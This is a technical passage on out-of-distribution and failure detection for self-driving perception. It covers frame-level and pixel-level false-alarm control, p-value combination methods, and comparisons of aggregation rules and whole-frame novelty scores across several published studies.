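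An engineer can avoid modelling the dependence between boxes by ranking whole frames the way PLUM ranks boxes. The system compares a frame's combined score, such as its highest box score, with those of ordinary reference frames. If the new frame is exchangeable with the reference frames, the bound on false alarms holds however the boxes within a frame depend on each other. In principle, 19 reference frames are enough for a false-alarm rate of 5%. But that guarantee is an average over possible reference sets, and any particular set of 19 has a 14% chance of giving a true rate above 10%. The reference frames should also come from many different drives, because consecutive frames are nearly identical.

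Even a false-alarm rate of 5% per frame is too high for a car that acts on every alarm, because at 25 frames per second it produces more than one false alarm per second on average.

### Two million pixels

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per pixel means about 2,100 false alarms in an ordinary frame of 2,048 × 1,024 pixels. Dividing a 5% per-frame rate by the number of pixels gives a per-pixel rate of about one in 42 million, or one false alarm every 20 frames.

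The true number of tests is much smaller. If the segmenter's features are 16 pixels apart, the score map has only 128 × 64 = 8,192 positions. Interpolation cannot produce a value above the highest original value, so if no position exceeds the threshold, no pixel does either. Dividing by 8,192 is therefore enough. In the Gaussian example, this lowers the threshold from about 5.5 to 4.4. Neighbouring positions also depend on overlapping parts of the image, so there are effectively fewer than 8,192 independent tests.

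### Combining p-values

The rank value of an object is a p-value, the probability that a known object would look at least as unusual. Statisticians have several ways to combine $m$ p-values into one. Fisher's method adds their logarithms:

$$X=-2\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln p_i .$$

If the p-values are independent and all the objects are known, $X$ follows a chi-square distribution with $2m$ degrees of freedom. The Cauchy combination instead averages a function that grows very large as a p-value approaches zero:

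$$T=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\tan\!\big(\pi(\tfrac12-p_i)\big).$$

The table applies these methods and the Bonferroni correction to two frames with 20 boxes each. The first frame has one very unusual object, and in the second every object looks slightly unusual.

| Method | One box at 0.001, the rest at 0.5 | All boxes at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest p-value times 20, at most 1 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Fisher | 0.46 | 0.009 |
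| Cauchy | 0.02 | 0.20 |

At a 5% false-alarm rate, Fisher's method misses the single unusual object and catches the general shift, while the other two methods do the opposite. Fisher's method is also the most sensitive to dependence between p-values. If all 20 boxes in each ordinary frame had the same p-value, it would raise a false alarm in 25% of those frames. The Cauchy combination tolerates many forms of dependence when the false-alarm rate is low. P-values computed from one reference set are dependent even if the new objects are independent, because a reference set whose objects happen to look too familiar makes every new object seem more unusual.

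Ranking $X$ against its values on ordinary frames removes the need for independent p-values. A car could also use Fisher's method and the smallest p-value as two separate alarms, each with a false-alarm rate of 2.5%. The combined rate would be at most 5%, and the car could respond differently to an obstacle and to fog.

### Comparing the rules on street scenes

Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *ValUES*, compared two aggregation rules on driving images, using uncertainty scores instead of feature densities. They trained a segmenter on scenes from the video game GTA V and treated real Cityscapes images as OOD. One rule summed the uncertainty of all pixels, while the other summed it within a sliding window of 10 × 10 pixels and kept the highest sum. The table gives AUROC for whole images. Disagreement is the part of the uncertainty that comes from differences between several predictions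 for the same image.

| Pixel uncertainty | Highest window | Whole-image sum |
|---|---|---|
| One minus softmax confidence, one network | 33% | 70% |
| Entropy, ensemble of five | 33% | 72% |
| Disagreement, ensemble of five | 91% | 90% |
| Disagreement, altered copies of the image | 93% | 94% |

Softmax confidence can be useful or worse than chance, depending on the rule for combining scores. Kahl and colleagues had randomly replaced some class labels, such as "road" and "car", with alternative labels. This probably explains the 33%, because even familiar game images then contained very ambiguous patches. Disagreement is less affected by such ambiguity, and the choice of rule hardly matters for it.

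Guarino and colleagues tested more rules on ten datasets, most of them medical or biological, using the disagreement between passes with random units switched off. The mean was close to chance on six of the ten but did well on the shift from GTA to Cityscapes. Another rule did better there by ignoring the amount of uncertainty and measuring where it lies:

$$\frac{\sum_i u_iw_i}{\sum_i u_i},$$

where $u_i$ is the uncertainty of pixel $i$ and $w_i$ is the density of edges in the uncertainty map around it. The real images had blurrier uncertainty maps, so less of their uncertainty lay along edges.

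Since no aggregation rule was best everywhere, Guarino and colleagues also applied several rules to each image and fitted a Gaussian mixture to the resulting vectors from familiar images. A new image's score is its negative log density under this mixture. This is like a feature-density score whose features are the outputs of the aggregation rules. The mixture score was among the best methods on average, along with two rules that first average the uncertainty within each predicted class.

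In both studies, the driving test changes the entire image, which favours rules that respond to a general shift. It does not show which rule would best detect a single box on a familiar road. Different rules could also work better for feature-density scores, because these rise on unfamiliar asphalt even when the segmenter labels it with high confidence.

### One feature vector per frame

Instead of combining many scores, an engineer can describe the whole frame by one feature vector and score that. Ranjbar, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Scene Novelty Prediction from Unsupervised Discriminative Feature Learning*, trained a ResNet-18 to treat every training image as a class of its own. If $v_i$ is the 256-number feature vector of image $i$, a new vector $v$ belongs to that image with probability

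$$P(i\mid v)=\frac{\exp(v_i^\top v/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(v_j^\top v/\tau)} ,$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharply the model separates the images. This needs no labels and tends to place similar scenes close together. They then fitted one Gaussian to all the training vectors and scored new frames by Mahalanobis distance.

Ranjbar and colleagues trained on 11,000 BDD100K images taken in clear daylight. Other clear daytime images from BDD100K were closest to the training data, followed by KITTI's good-weather images of German streets, then BDD100K's American daytime images in cloud, rain, fog or snow, and finally night images. In a second test, on 100 clear daytime images and 115 night images, a segmenter tended to make larger errors on frames farther from the training data, but with much scatter. The paper presents these driving results only as plots, so it gives no false-alarm rate for a usable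 threshold.

Arnez, Montoya Vasquez and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Representation Entropy Density for Distribution Shift Detection*, score whole images for both detectors and segmenters. They run the network several times with random units or blocks of the feature map switched off, and use entropy to measure how much the internal features vary between runs. A density model fitted to these entropies on familiar images then gives the score. They report results comparable to the best existing methods, with less computation than other approaches that sample repeatedly. The LaRD score that Montoya and colleagues used for individual boxes is a simplified version of this method that skips the repeated runs and models the features directly.

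Pooling discards the position of anything unusual and dilutes the signal from small objects. Suppose an obstacle fills 4 of 8,192 positions and raises one feature there by 20 units. The frame average of that feature rises by only 0.01. If the average varies by 0.1 between ordinary frames, the obstacle's effect is too small to detect, while fog that raises the feature by 0.3 everywhere stands out.

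Results from Keser and colleagues seem to contradict this. They fitted density models to one vector per frame from large pretrained networks, with Cityscapes as ID data. Their best combination, a normalizing flow on Grounding DINO features, had an AUROC of 95% on Lost and Found, whose obstacles are often small. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary frames, the flow accepted 16% of the Lost and Found frames. But those frames also show different places from Cityscapes, such as industrial areas and car parks, so the flow may have responded to the surroundings rather than the obstacles. A better test would compare frames of the same road with and without the obstacle.

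Keser and colleagues came closer to isolating the object by using Cityscapes images into which a generative model had painted new objects. The flow accepted only 2% of them, while a Gaussian mixture on the same features accepted 58%. The test still does not isolate the object, because the painting itself can leave traces.

The results for weather are clearer. At the same setting, the flow accepted at most 8% of real frames with fog, darkness or snow, but 35% of those with rain. Results also depended on the backbone. With the larger of two DINOv2 networks, the flow accepted 54% of frames with dense artificial fog, but with Grounding DINO it accepted none. Insensitivity to fog is a weakness in a weather alarm but could be an advantage in an obstacle detector, which should not flag the whole road because of fog.

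On the same Lost and Found frames, scores from an ordinary segmenter did much worse, with an AUROC of 50% for the energy score and 68% for nearest neighbours. Such gaps do not necessarily mean that the pixel-level information is poor. Kahl and colleagues criticise a medical study that compared a Mahalanobis distance with averaged pixel scores, because averaging alone could have made the pixel scores perform worse.

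### Can a whole-frame score reveal a missed person?

If the detector draws no boxes in a frame, there are no box scores to combine, so only a pixel score or a whole-frame score can raise an alarm. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* tests whether whole-frame scores can warn that a detector has missed a person. It uses general photographs from MS-COCO, not driving footage. It labels an image unsafe if YOLOv8 misses at least one person in it, and safe otherwise.

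The study fits three novelty scores to YOLOv8's feature maps on safe training images. The first is the nearest-neighbour distance. The second computes Gram matrices, which measure how strongly pairs of channels respond together, and flags values outside the training range. The third, ViM, measures the part of the features that lies outside their 100 main directions of variation.

The study's own method, KGFP, trains on examples of both safe and unsafe images. It turns YOLOv8's features and a DINO description of the image into two 64-number vectors, and a large angle between them signals a likely missed detection. Each method rejects suspicious images, using a threshold set to reject 5% of safe ones. The table gives the share of people that YOLOv8 detects in the accepted images and the AUROC for separating unsafe images from safe ones. COCO-O contains cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade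 objects, tattoos and bad weather.

| Gate | MS-COCO: people detected | MS-COCO: AUROC | COCO-O: people detected | COCO-O: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | – | 29.1% | – |
| Gram matrices | 65.4% | 52.5% | 29.8% | 52.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 65.1% | 54.3% | 32.8% | 68.9% |
| ViM | 65.5% | 53.3% | 32.4% | 66.2% |
| KGFP | 84.5% | 92.9% | 34.2% | 80.3% |

On ordinary photographs, the novelty scores are barely better than chance. A detector can easily miss a person who is partly hidden or far away, even when the image as a whole is not unusual. Nearest neighbours and ViM do better on COCO-O, where the misses often occur in images with an unfamiliar style.

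Learning from labelled failures gives KGFP an advantage, but labels alone do not explain its result, since a classifier trained on the same labels with only DINO features reached 69.1% on MS-COCO. Combining both networks' features seems to matter most, because replacing the angle with an ordinary classifier lowered KGFP's score only from 84.5% to 83.7%. Part of the gain may come from rejecting crowded images, where a detector has more people to miss.

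The threshold also transfers poorly. In the COCO-O images that KGFP accepts, YOLOv8 detects 34.2% of the people, according to the study's results table, although the study's conclusion also gives about 85% for unfamiliar styles. In the bad-weather images, the part of COCO-O most relevant to driving, KGFP raised the share of people detected from 66.1% to 71.4%, compared with 68.3% for the nearest-neighbour score.
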